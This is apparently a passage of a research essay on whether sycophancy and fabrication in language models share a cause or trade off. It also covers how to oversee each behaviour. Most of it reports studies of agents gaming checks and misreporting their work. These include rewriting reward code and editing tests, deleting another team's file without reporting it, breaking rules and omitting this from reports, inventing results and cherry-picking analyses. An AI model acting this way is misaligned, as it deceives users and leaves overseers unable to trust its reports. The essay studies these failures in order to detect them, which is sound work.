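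Other results suggest that misleading behaviours can be separate inside a model. Wen and colleagues tried to detect wrong programs with a probe on the model's internal activations. A similar probe had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but theirs did little better than guessing on the model trained with the two easy tests. If that model had an internal sign of its errors, it differed from the one the probe had learned. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* found that even within sycophancy, agreement and praise are separable.

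Greenblatt also stops short of proposing a single cause. Greenblatt attributes most of the overselling to a mix of motives that happened to do well in training, and only some of it to one coherent idea of apparent success. In newer systems, Greenblatt thinks, a model's efforts to make its work look good may also contribute to conversations in which chatbots encourage users' delusions. But Greenblatt guesses that the main cause in older models such as GPT-4o was a tendency to go along with the user's mood, and that this is mostly unrelated to apparent-success-seeking. These are impressions, but they come from the person whose description of overselling best fits the one-cause view.

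A bigger problem for the view is that the base models Yao and colleagues tested already deferred to users' claims, although no grader had rewarded them. A defender can reply that models learn the tendency in pretraining and graders only amplify it. Fabrication can also appear before any reward, since Wen and colleagues' model invented evidence before RLHF and Naboulsi's base models invented some citations.

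This reply is reasonable, but accepting it means giving up part of the thesis. If a model learns deference from text in which people defer to experts, and learns to invent sources from text that is full of references, then the two behaviours have different origins, and the grader amplifies both without being the cause of either.

Højmark and colleagues' method could help to show whether the two behaviours share a cause or only something that amplifies both. Researchers could teach some copies of a checkpoint that the grader rewards agreeing with users, and others that it rewards correcting them, and then measure sycophancy in each. They could do the same for false success claims and repeat both tests as outcome-based training continues. If both behaviours became more sensitive to these beliefs together, the model would probably have learned a general habit of doing what it believes the grader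 rewards. If only the success claims did, it would more likely have learned two separate habits.

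## Whether less of one means more of the other

If sycophancy and fabrication came from one habit of satisfying graders, reducing either would probably reduce both. The division between approval and outcomes suggests a less welcome possibility, that a developer who relies less on people's ratings and more on checked results gets less flattery and more invention. People who say that the two behaviours "trade off" can mean any of three things:

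1. Among released models, those that score low on one behaviour score high on the other. Testing this requires both scores for the same models, ideally many of them.
2. Within one model, training against one behaviour raises the other. Testing this requires an intervention on one behaviour, measurements of the other before and after, and a control model that receives the same amount of unrelated training.
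3. In a training budget of fixed size, more of one kind of reward means less of the other. Testing this requires several training runs that differ only in the mix.

Each can be true without the others. For example, a company might face a real choice between rewards and still reduce both behaviours by fixing its graders.

### Models that took both kinds of test

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models. They published the results in August, in posts by OpenAI (2025) and on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*. Anthropic tested for sycophancy and OpenAI for hallucination, so together the posts cover both behaviours.

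Anthropic found some sycophancy in every model except o3, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. In OpenAI's tests, which did not allow web browsing, o3 and the smaller o4-mini hallucinated more than Anthropic's Claude models, which refused to answer up to 70% of the questions.

| Model | Sycophancy in Anthropic's tests | Hallucination in OpenAI's tests |
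|---|---|---|
| o3 | the only model without a problem | higher, with fewer refusals |
| o4-mini | some | higher, with fewer refusals |
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | some | lower, with up to 70% refusals |

The rows for o3 and Claude fit a trade-off, but the row for o4-mini does not. o3, which had become notorious for inventing actions, was also the least inclined to flatter. OpenAI released o4-mini alongside o3 and trained both with large-scale reinforcement learning, yet o4-mini showed some sycophancy and hallucinated more than o3. "Some" is a coarse measure, so o4-mini may have been only slightly more sycophantic than o3.

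Claude's low hallucination rate also came largely from declining to answer, and the Claude models' accuracy was still low when they answered. A model that abstains often can give fewer wrong answers than one that knows more, as GPT-5-mini did compared with o4-mini on SimpleQA. A developer can produce this difference by changing how much it rewards abstention, without necessarily changing how much the model flatters users.

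The exercise also included tests of scheming, which look for deliberate deception in pursuit of a goal. The model o3 did well on these, and only Sonnet 4 was comparable. A model can evidently invent many facts without being unusually prone to strategic deception, so "fabrication" may be too broad a category to have a simple trade-off with sycophancy. OpenAI warned that its tests were deliberately hard and did not support exact comparisons or sweeping claims. It also reported that GPT-5, which it released shortly before the posts, improved substantially on the previous generation in both sycophancy and hallucination.

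### Gray Swan's cheating rates

On 1 December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One of its benchmarks offers a wider comparison of newer models, measuring how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected.

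The table gives the results for some of the 20 models. The figures for the Claude models and Grok come from *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a report on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
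| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Developers almost certainly trained all of these models heavily on checked outcomes, since that is now the usual way to make a capable agent. Yet the highest cheating rate is nearly eighty times the lowest, and Google's three models alone cover most of that range. Outcome-based training therefore doesn't by itself determine how much a model cheats. The quality of the checks, the amount of direct training for honesty, and the model's ability must also matter a great deal, though the tracker's data can't separate their effects.

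Cheating also differs from fabrication. In one scenario that Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a build cache, a store of files shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team still needed and finished without filing a report. That was reward hacking and a serious omission, but the agent invented nothing. In Smyth and colleagues' benchmark, Claude Fable 5 usually claimed a complete review when it had not opened every file, whereas its successor, Fable 5.2, rarely cheated in Gray Swan's benchmark. Anthropic may have improved the model in between, but a low rate of cheating is poor evidence that a model reports its work honestly.

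Gray Swan has a sycophancy benchmark too, on which Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0%, close to its 18.6% for cheating. One model's results can't show whether the two scores rise together. Even with both scores for all 20 models, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.44 in either direction to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Several of the models also come from the same developer, so they are not 20 independent cases.

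Developers' system cards are a less promising source for this comparison. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has a chapter on hallucinations and two tests of whether the model deceives its users, one in coding and one with a broken search tool. Its chapters on model safety, health, hallucinations and alignment have no separate section on sycophancy. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) has a test called "Blocker Deception", which the September card does not list. A table that paired one company's deception scores with another's sycophancy scores would mostly reflect differences between the tests.

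### Why a comparison of released models can mislead

Better data on released models would still leave the second and third meanings open. Suppose a model's sycophancy $S$ and fabrication $F$ depend on two choices by its developer, the share $w$ of reward that comes from approval and the amount $h$ of training aimed directly at honesty:

$$S = s_0 + w - h, \qquad F = f_0 - w - h$$

Here $s_0$ and $f_0$ are constants. For any single developer with a fixed $h$, this is a perfect trade-off, since every shift towards approval raises sycophancy and lowers fabrication by the same amount. Across models from many developers, however,

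$$\mathrm{Cov}(S, F) = \mathrm{Var}(h) - \mathrm{Var}(w)$$

If developers differ more in how hard they train for honesty than in how they mix their rewards, models that flatter less will also tend to fabricate less, and an outsider comparing them will not see the trade-off that each developer faces. Conversely, if the companies that worry most about flattery happen to worry least about invented results, there will appear to be a trade-off between the two behaviours even if they are unrelated.

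General ability can have the same effect as $h$. A model with more knowledge has less need to guess and less reason to change its answers when users object. This should lower both scores in the strongest models and make the two behaviours seem more closely linked than they are.

### Are reasoning models less sycophantic?

Reasoning models receive more outcome-based training than ordinary chat models, so several researchers have compared the two. If the trade-off existed in the first sense, reasoning models should flatter users less.

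Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025), in *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, asked models whether the writers of 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake, were lying or telling the truth. Truth-bias, the share of all reviews that a model judged truthful, averaged 59.3% in three reasoning models and 71.0% in three ordinary models from the same companies. OpenAI's o3 (54.5%) and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet (44.8%) had a lower truth-bias than their ordinary counterparts, but DeepSeek's R1 had a higher one, at 78.7% against 55.3% for DeepSeek-V3.

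Truth-bias is only loosely related to sycophancy. The reviewer is not the user, so believing the review does not mean deferring to anyone in the conversation. Jittham (2026) tested sycophancy more directly in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*. After the same six models had judged a review, a user told them they were wrong, stated the opposite verdict and asked them to reconsider.

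The reasoning models gave up a right answer in 17.3% of trials on average, and the other models in 21.5%, a difference that Jittham did not find statistically significant. o3 gave up a right answer more often than GPT-4.1, in 18.0% of trials against 13.0%. But o3 had also judged more of the reviews correctly in a single turn, 73.5% against 56.0%, so each model gave up roughly a quarter of its right answers.

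About 73% of the answers that o3 changed had been right, the same as its initial accuracy. Whether an answer was right seems to have had little effect on whether o3 yielded. This may be partly because the model had little evidence for its verdict, on a question where people do only slightly better than chance.

R1 and V3 are the most informative pair because DeepSeek trained both from the same base model. R1 treated more of the reviews as credible, but gave up right answers less often when the user objected (19.5% of trials, compared with 27.5% for V3). So one model can apparently be more credulous towards a text than another, yet less deferential to a user.

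The exact figures call for some caution because some are inconsistent. If o3 began with 73.5% right, lost 18.0 points under pressure and gained 6.5 from corrections, it should have ended at 62.0%, but Jittham reports 66.5%. Jittham also gives the average rise in truth-bias under pressure as 12.8 points, but the rates for the individual models imply about 11.2. All six models are now old.

Comparing models this way confuses the effect of reasoning with the effects of their other differences. Feng and colleagues avoided this by asking the same model to answer either directly or after reasoning step by step. The prompt included a wrong suggestion attributed to the user or to a Stanford professor. The table shows how often models adopted the suggestion when their original answer had been correct.

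| Model | User: direct | User: reasoning | Professor: direct | Professor: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.3% | 8.2% | 83.9% | 20.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.5% | 25.1% | 50.7% | 18.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.9% | 14.5% | 50.4% | 23.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1% | 23.9% | 77.3% | 44.2% |
| o3-mini | 5.5% | 1.3% | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1% | 17.2% | 16.0% | 25.1% |

Reasoning reduced deference in five of the six models, often by a lot, and increased it in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The figures for o3-mini are weak evidence about reasoning, because that model reasons privately even when prompted to answer directly.

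When reasoning led a model towards the user's wrong answer, it sometimes contained invented facts that supported that answer. Reasoning could therefore make sycophancy rarer but make the sycophancy that remains more likely to involve fabrication. Feng and colleagues did not measure whether total fabrication rose. In another setting, Yin and colleagues found a small rise in invented tools when they switched on reasoning in two Qwen3 models.

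Letting a model think before it answers seems to make it defer less and invent slightly more. This is the best candidate for a real trade-off in the evidence so far, and it doesn't depend directly on the reward. It would explain o3's results in the joint evaluation even if outcome rewards had never taught it to invent anything. But the evidence for the two effects comes from different models and different tests, and reasoning doesn't always help, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results show.

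### When training in one behaviour changes the other

A few experiments changed one behaviour in a model and measured the effect on others. In the two best known, one bad behaviour led to others, which is the opposite of a trade-off.

In the older paper, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks, each of which offered a more serious way to cheat than the one before. The early tasks rewarded the model for echoing a user's politics and for overrating a user's work. In a later one, the model could falsely claim success by editing a checklist to show unfinished tasks as complete. The last task gave the model access to the code that calculated its own reward.

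Some of what the model learned carried over to new tasks. A model trained only on the two kinds of flattery sometimes altered the checklist, although it had never been rewarded for that. After training on every task but the last, the model rewrote its reward code in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in 7 of those it also edited the tests that might have exposed the change. A model without this training never rewrote its reward code in 100,000 trials.

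The researchers then retrained the model not to flatter, and it tampered less often but did not stop. This is one of the few direct tests of the second meaning. But the tampering rates were tiny, and the researchers had designed the tasks to lead from one kind of cheating to the next. They also chose the reward for flattery themselves, so the experiment can't show whether ordinary raters would set off the same progression. The experiment matters historically because it made spillover from flattery to falsified records a serious possibility before anyone had seen o3.

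*Persona Vectors*, by Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), looked at spillover inside the model. To find the direction that corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy, the researchers gave a model instructions to show the trait and instructions to avoid it, then subtracted the average internal activations:

$$v_{\text{trait}} = \bar h_{\text{with trait}} - \bar h_{\text{without trait}}$$

They did this for sycophancy, malice and hallucination, by which they meant making up facts instead of admitting ignorance. They then fine-tuned two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on responses that displayed one of the traits or contained mistakes in subjects such as maths and medicine. Data chosen to teach one trait often strengthened the others too, as did some of the data that contained only mistakes.

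Models that fine-tuning moved further along a trait's own direction tended to show that trait more strongly afterwards, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.97. Movement along other traits' directions predicted the trait less well, with correlations between 0.34 and 0.86. Sycophancy and hallucination were therefore partly distinct inside these models, but training that shifted one trait usually shifted others too.

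The models in *Persona Vectors* were trained to imitate examples rather than to earn rewards, so these results concern how the behaviours are connected, not whether approval-based or outcome-based training produces them. Results about teaching a trait also may not apply to removing one. If bad examples raise sycophancy and hallucination together, good examples might lower them together, but penalising a model for agreeing with false beliefs may make it object to users more and invent reasons for its objections.

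Anthropic also reported in August 2026 that models which learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour, according to InternetUA. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI systems propose training methods and data to optimise several safety benchmarks at once. Across ten kinds of failure, the best methods significantly reduced the ones they targeted and largely preserved general ability. This makes it less likely that every improvement in one kind of honesty worsens another. But because the methods were meant to improve several benchmarks at once, the results can't show what happens to fabrication when a developer trains against sycophancy alone.

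The main evidence on the other side comes from the training stages of Tülu 3. The RLVR stage worsened abstention but barely changed sycophancy, which suggests that fabrication and sycophancy are independent. Preference training seems to have reduced one fault while worsening the other, but only if sycophancy is measured by agreement with users' opinions.

Sycophancy and fabrication tend to change together when training teaches one of them directly, and more independently when a developer changes the general kind of reward. Nobody appears to have shown that training a model against sycophancy makes it fabricate more.

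### A fixed budget of reward

Developers have a limited training budget, so more of one kind of training seems almost by definition to mean less of the other. Whether this also produces a trade-off in behaviour depends on what the developer holds fixed, as the reweighting formula from Shapira and colleagues illustrates.

As an invented example, suppose 80% of a model's responses are honest, 10% are sycophantic and 10% are fabricated. Raters score sycophantic responses 1 unit above the rest, and a flawed outcome check scores fabricated ones 1 unit above the rest. If approval has weight $w$ and the check has weight $1-w$, training at pressure $k$ multiplies the sycophantic share by $e^{kw}$ and the fabricated share by $e^{k(1-w)}$. The three shares are then rescaled to total 100%.

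| Weight on approval | Pressure | Sycophantic | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 45.1% | 6.1% |
| 50% | 2 | 20.2% | 20.2% |
| 0% | 2 | 6.1% | 45.1% |
| 50% | 4 | 32.4% | 32.4% |

Moving weight from approval to the check at a pressure of 2 reduces sycophancy and increases fabrication. Training harder on an even mix increases both. Researchers studying the same rewards would therefore conclude that the behaviours trade off if they varied the weights, but that they rise together if they varied the length of training.

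Part of the trade-off in the table arises because both rates are shares of the same total. Raters in this example score fabricated and honest responses equally, but with all the weight on approval, fabrication still falls from 10% to 6.1% because sycophantic responses make up more of the total. On tasks where the model has nobody to agree with, the fabrication rate would not change.

The trade-off also weakens if raters can't spot invented facts. If they scored fabricated responses 0.8 units above honest ones, pure approval training at a pressure of 2 would raise sycophantic responses to about 36% and fabricated ones to about 24%. The shop assistant that Liang and colleagues trained on customers' satisfaction may be an example, since its fabrications increased greatly without any outcome reward.

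A developer can change what each reward favours as well as its weight. Shi and colleagues' fix, rewarding "I don't know" on unanswerable problems, used only a tenth of the training data, which leaves most of the data available for reducing sycophancy. But they did not measure sycophancy, and no published experiment appears to have varied the mix of rewards at a fixed total and tracked both sycophancy and fabrication.

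### An experiment that could settle it

Such an experiment would start from one base model and change only the reward. The model would first need a little supervised fine-tuning so that it can hold a conversation. This fine-tuning should use responses that people wrote, because responses from an existing chatbot could pass on sycophancy or a habit of guessing before the experiment begins.

The prompts would be questions and coding tasks with known answers, and some of the users would state a mistaken opinion. Each response would end with a short account of what the model did. Both graders could then score the same kind of response:

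- One copy of the model earns its reward from people, or from a reward model trained on their choices. They see the conversation but have no answer key and no record of the model's actions.
- A second copy earns its reward from a program that checks the final answer or runs the tests, and ignores everything else.
- A third copy trains on an even mix of the two rewards.
- A fourth copy earns its reward for something harmless, such as keeping to a given length. It shows how much either behaviour drifts through training alone.

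Researchers would measure both behaviours at regular checkpoints. They could test for sycophancy with multiple-choice questions in which only the user's stated view changes, and for fabrication with neutral tasks that have complete logs. To detect a rise from 20% to 23% with 80% power, they would need about 2,900 responses from each of the two models they compare. They would also have to repeat every training run several times, because results could easily differ by more than three percentage points between repeated runs.

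The experiment should compare the copies at equal distances from the starting model as well as after equal numbers of training steps. Otherwise it would repeat the problem in Yin and colleagues' study, where the model that made up more tools had also learned more from its training.

| If the behaviours | Approval reward | Outcome reward |
|---|---|---|
| trade off | sycophancy rises, fabrication falls | fabrication rises, sycophancy falls |
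| are independent | sycophancy rises, fabrication stays level | fabrication rises, sycophancy stays level |
| move together | both rise | both rise |

"Rises" and "falls" are relative to the copy with the harmless reward. The two columns might well differ, with the approval reward raising both behaviours and the outcome reward raising only fabrication. The even mix would test the budget idea directly, because it would show whether half the approval reward produces half the sycophancy or the two rewards interfere with each other.

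Testing the second meaning would require one more round of training. Researchers would take the finished copies and penalise only agreement with false beliefs, using prompts that give the model no work to report, then measure false success claims on the neutral tasks. They would also run the reverse test, penalising false reports and measuring deference. Each copy would need a control copy given the same amount of training on something unrelated. If false reports increased in the copies trained against sycophancy but not in their controls, that would be a trade-off within a model.

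## What oversight each behaviour needs

Nobody has run that experiment, but developers still have to check the models they release. If approval-based and outcome-based training make models dishonest in different ways, each behaviour should need its own kind of check. It is hard to find someone fit to judge sycophancy, because the user who receives the flattery usually likes it. Fabrication can often be checked against a record of what happened, but getting somebody to look at it is hard.

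### Why satisfied users are poor judges of sycophancy

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) compared how often 11 models and ordinary people endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. The models did so 49% more often on average. The test included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel. The community had judged the writer to be in the wrong in all of these posts, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

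The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who got the sycophantic model were about 25% more convinced that they had been right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Yet participants rated sycophantic answers roughly 9–15% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. They often called the sycophantic model "objective" or "fair". A developer who trained on these ratings would reinforce the answers that had made people's judgment worse. The comparison was stark, though, because the non-sycophantic model disapproved of what the user had done and there was no neutral version.

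*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared finer grades of sycophancy, using four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their standing instructions. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version with no special instructions and 8.7% for a strongly sycophantic one. About 400 people then each used one of the versions to discuss policy questions or get feedback on an email. They rated the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but their ratings of the ordinary and strongly sycophantic versions did not differ significantly. Each study had only about 50 people per version, so it could have missed a modest difference. Policy discussions and email feedback also give users little chance to catch a factual error.

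Users sometimes object to too much agreement. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) randomly assigned 1,500 participants to an ordinary chatbot, one prompted to be more sycophantic, or no chatbot, and had them make decisions such as how to invest money or share it with a stranger. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration if it favoured the user's initial leaning. Its advice still moved people away from their initial leanings on average, probably because it contained enough useful information to outweigh the slant. So a sycophantic adviser can still improve a decision. For the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap was 59 points, and participants found it less useful and less enjoyable. But that version was much more sycophantic than anything on the market, so a developer would not have detected the ordinary level of sycophancy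 from low ratings.

In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), people worked on problems with a more and a less sycophantic chatbot, and the vast majority could not tell the two response styles apart. Asking the model is no more reliable than asking users. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared how models said they would behave with what they did, and found a correlation of only 0.04 when the models were asked directly. The models almost always denied being sycophantic.

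### Outside raters, paired prompts and audits

One remedy is to ask people with no stake in the answer. Cheng and colleagues used Reddit voters, who had nothing to lose by saying that a stranger had behaved badly. But outsiders have their own norms, and they can also believe a persuasive falsehood, as crowdworkers did in the study by Sharma and colleagues. They therefore need reference material to check the answer against.

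Raters also need the right instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that the crowdworkers behind hh-rlhf had to choose the more helpful response as if they had written the request themselves, which gives outside raters some of the user's stake in the answer. On contested moral and personal questions, their preference for the more agreeable response was 14.7 points, compared with 19.6 among Chatbot Arena's voters and 3.3 in Community Alignment. The datasets differ in other ways, so the instructions may explain only part of these differences. Instructions are easy to change, though, and a developer could test their effect by giving two groups of raters the same responses with different instructions.

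Paired prompts that differ only in the user's view can test for sycophancy without anyone judging how good an answer is. In one test, Naveed and Fain presented the same quarrel from each side and counted how often the model cleared both people of blame, so they didn't need to decide who was at fault.

A model that changes its answer when the request changes is not necessarily deferring to the user. In *Reporting Under Pressure*, Balani and Panda (2026) gave a model identical statistics with different requests, and scored changes in substance separately from changes in tone. With a neutral request, the model described a genuine effect correctly in all 30 runs. When the user asked for brutal criticism, it cast unwarranted doubt on the same effect in 29 of 30. Balani and Panda also used results from a study too small to show whether there was an effect. Asked to find anything positive in them,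 the model misdescribed the results all 30 times, but mostly by declaring too confidently that there was no effect. This error goes against what the user wanted, so a test that counted every change as deference would misclassify it.

The prompts also specified what the model should look for. A model that criticises on request may only be following instructions, so the test did not isolate sycophancy.

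Besides testing for sycophancy, developers can look for its cause by auditing what they reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend dividing preference data by whether the user's claim is valid and how open the user seems to criticism, then reweighting the parts where raters wrongly favoured agreement. Tests of the finished model need the same divisions. When given no user profile, the 14 models in their study agreed inappropriately 34.2% of the time with users who seemed closed to criticism and 14.0% of the time with users who seemed very open to it. A test set made up mostly of users who seem open to criticism would therefore make a model look much less sycophantic than it is.

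Anyone who reads a rubric can spot some of its faults. The supportiveness rubric in the same study penalised responses that "challenge the user's position", and another told the judge to treat users as the authority on their own situation. But other problems are hard to predict from reading the rubric. The model trained against empathy agreed inappropriately slightly more than the average for models with a neutral judge, although its training should have reduced such agreement. A developer can find such problems before training by showing the judge pairs of responses, one that agrees with a mistaken user and one that corrects them, and counting how often the judge prefers each.

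### Checking claims against the record

A false claim about work is easier to expose than sycophancy, because the person checking it needs the log, the files and a way to rerun the tests, rather than good taste or independence from the user.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured how much such records help. They had a language model audit the work of two systems that carry out research and write it up as a paper, checking for flaws such as reporting only favourable experiments. The auditor was right 51% of the time, about the same as chance, when it had only the paper, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. Both systems had sometimes made up their own datasets or used only part of the one provided without mentioning it in the paper.

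An auditor that is wrong a quarter of the time is still a weak safeguard. Reviewers can miss the evidence in a long log, so it helps to decide in advance what to look for. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) did this for 97 office tasks that an agent could complete only by breaking a rule. In one, the finance procedure required two signatures before a payment, and one was missing. For each task, a program checked the tool logs and the final state of the server, rather than the agent's report, to see whether the agent had touched the protected item.

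Twelve open models, told to keep going until the job was done, broke rules written in internal documents in 43.6% of runs, and their final reports often left this out. In a sample of 98 such violations, the agent had written the rule down before breaking it in 87, so ignorance of the rule rarely explains the omission. Comparing the report with the record finds omissions like these as well as fabrications. The benchmark kept its logs on a separate server from the agent's own computer, which is sensible for real work too.

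Records help less when the quality of the work is hard to judge. A reviewer can tell from a log that an agent opened forty papers, but not whether its summary of them is fair. Similarly, rerunning a program can confirm the number it printed without establishing that it answered the right question. The overselling that Greenblatt described was mostly on tasks like these. Someone has to judge how good the work is, and the person who commissioned it often hopes for good news. Checking such work therefore requires outside raters, as checking for sycophancy does, in addition to the log.

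### Paying for honest reports and for abstention

A developer can also grade the model's report separately from the result it describes. If one score covers both, admitting a failure can only lower that score. With separate scores, an accurate report of failure gets the same reward as an accurate report of success. Where there is a log, a program can do much of this grading. For example, an agent that claims to have run the tests gets the reward for its report only if the log contains the run.

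Abstention needs its own reward. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns 0 and "I don't know" earns $a$. A model with probability $q$ of being right scores higher on average by answering only if $q > a$, so a reward of 0.3 makes abstaining the better choice whenever the model is less than 30% sure. The same reward can work for an agent that reports that it could not finish a task.

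Rewarding a model for abstaining could teach it to stop trying hard problems. Early in training it may solve only 10% of them, and it would then get three times as much reward by abstaining on all of them as by trying. With little practice, it might never improve. Shi and colleagues avoided this by rewarding "I don't know" only on problems they had made unanswerable. That works if the developer knows which problems are unanswerable. Otherwise the size of the reward may have to change as the model improves. Bottman and Oblomkov tried such a schedule, giving generous rewards for valid attempts at first and smaller ones later.

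### Confessions

Separate grading is harder when no log settles what the model did wrong. For this case, OpenAI described its method of training models to make confessions in December 2025. It works in three steps:

1. The model answers the user and earns the usual reward for qualities such as correctness, style and helpfulness.
2. A new message asks for a report on that answer. The model lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it met each one, and notes anything it was unsure about.
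3. A separate reward model scores the report for completeness and accuracy. This score never affects the reward for the answer.

Under confession training, a model that cheated keeps any reward it earned by cheating and can earn more by admitting it. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare this to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in.

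The obvious objection is that a model which can fool one grader can fool another. Barak and colleagues reply that the confession grader doesn't have to be hard to fool. Let $h$ be the probability that it accepts an honest admission and $d$ the probability that it accepts a false denial. Honesty earns more on average whenever

$$h > d$$

Suppose a coding problem is so hard that an honest attempt passes 10% of the time and a cheat passes 50% of the time. Cheating then earns more reward. If the model is then asked whether it cheated, a denial might also succeed half the time. But if it admits cheating, it can show exactly how it did so, and a grader can confirm one specific fault far more easily than it can search for every possible fault. If the grader accepts 90% of such admissions, admitting the cheat earns more reward than denying it, even though the grader is as easy to fool as before.

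OpenAI tested this with a grader that was bad at counting. The model had to alternate between sentences of exactly 12 and exactly 18 words. It learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, and the grader increasingly accepted them. The same grader scored the confessions, but these became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

The inequality can also reverse. If a grader accepts 99% of denials because the fault is subtle, but only 95% of admissions because it is complicated, denying the fault earns slightly more than admitting it. The argument is therefore strongest for faults that are easy to demonstrate, such as a test that never ran, though the log already records many of these. It is weakest for difficult work, where confessions would be most valuable.

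OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on evaluations designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of all responses. As a share of its violations, the figure would be higher, at 11% if the model misbehaved in 40% of responses and 44% if it misbehaved in 10%.

*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary of the research, reports results from five tests of hallucination. The model hallucinated and admitted it in 39.2% of cases, and hallucinated without admitting it in 2.9%, so it confessed to about 93% of its hallucinations. In another 11% of cases, about a fifth of the responses without a hallucination, it confessed to one anyway. False confessions matter more in ordinary use, where most answers are sound. If only 2% of answers contained a hallucination and the other rates stayed the same, fewer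 than one in ten confessions would be true. In one of the twelve evaluations, the model confessed to less than half of its misbehaviour.

The main limit is that a model can't confess to what it doesn't recognise as wrong, so this check rarely catches honest mistakes. OpenAI found that almost all missed confessions came from genuine confusion, such as an ambiguous instruction or an error the model had not noticed. Barak and colleagues add that a model might answer every question in the form honestly and still leave out a problem nobody thought to ask about. A confession also comes after the fact, and while it can alert a user or developer to bad behaviour, it does not penalise it.

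This limit is probably more serious for sycophancy. A model that invented a citation can check its answer against what it knows, but one that praised a weak essay may count the praise as helpful encouragement. The confession would reveal the flattery only if the model listed candid criticism among its objectives. The denials in *Strangers to Themselves* give little reason for optimism, although those models were describing situations in general and had not been trained to confess.

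Confession training changes the same model that answers users, so it could in principle affect its ordinary answers. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes an alternative that puts the honest reporter in a small set of extra weights. These weights stay switched off while the main model answers, so training them cannot change its answers.

### A data analysis that pleases its user

Suppose a user believes that a training scheme raised wages and asks an agent to analyse the data. To the user's delight, the agent replies that the data support this, with a p-value of 0.03, meaning that a result at least this strong would occur only 3% of the time if the scheme had no effect. The agent could have produced this report in several ways, each of which leaves different evidence.

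An agent might have made up the numbers it reports. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tested two agents, Claude Code and Codex, on published analyses that could not be reproduced from the available material. When the prompt nudged them to confirm the published result, both sometimes dropped their correct judgment that the analysis was impossible and filled the gaps with numbers from the original paper. Their accuracy on these tasks fell to 70% and 60%. A reviewer can detect this immediately by checking the log, because no program printed the number. Comparing responses to the prompt with and without the nudge also works if the agent admits the problem when the nudge is absent.

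The agent might instead have run many analyses and reported the best. Twenty independent tests on data with no real effects have a 64% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, asked four frontier agents for a compelling finding in simulated data with no effects. The agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time, compared with 5% for an analysis fixed in advance. Rerunning the reported analysis wouldn't reveal this selection, because it would give the same p-value of 0.03. The log may list the other attempts, but someone has to read it and work out how much they matter. A paired prompt won't detect the problem if the agent prefers striking results whatever the user believes.

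Gunsilius and colleagues therefore vary the data instead of the user. They take random parts of the dataset, run the agent's chosen analysis on each, and note where it looks at least as favourable as in the original report. Then they reset the agent, give it these smaller datasets and see how often it chooses the same analysis again. The ratio

$$\lambda = \frac{\Pr(\text{same choice} \mid \text{favourable result})}{\Pr(\text{same choice})}$$

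measures how far the choice depends on the result. If there is no real effect, Bayes' rule implies that the reported p-value should be multiplied by $\lambda$. With a ratio of 2, the user's 0.03 becomes 0.06, which is no longer significant at the usual 5% level. On data about immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant, although it had explicitly tried to restrain its own search. The method needs many runs of the agent, and it assumes that the agent describes its analysis accurately. A developer would have to rule out fabrication first.

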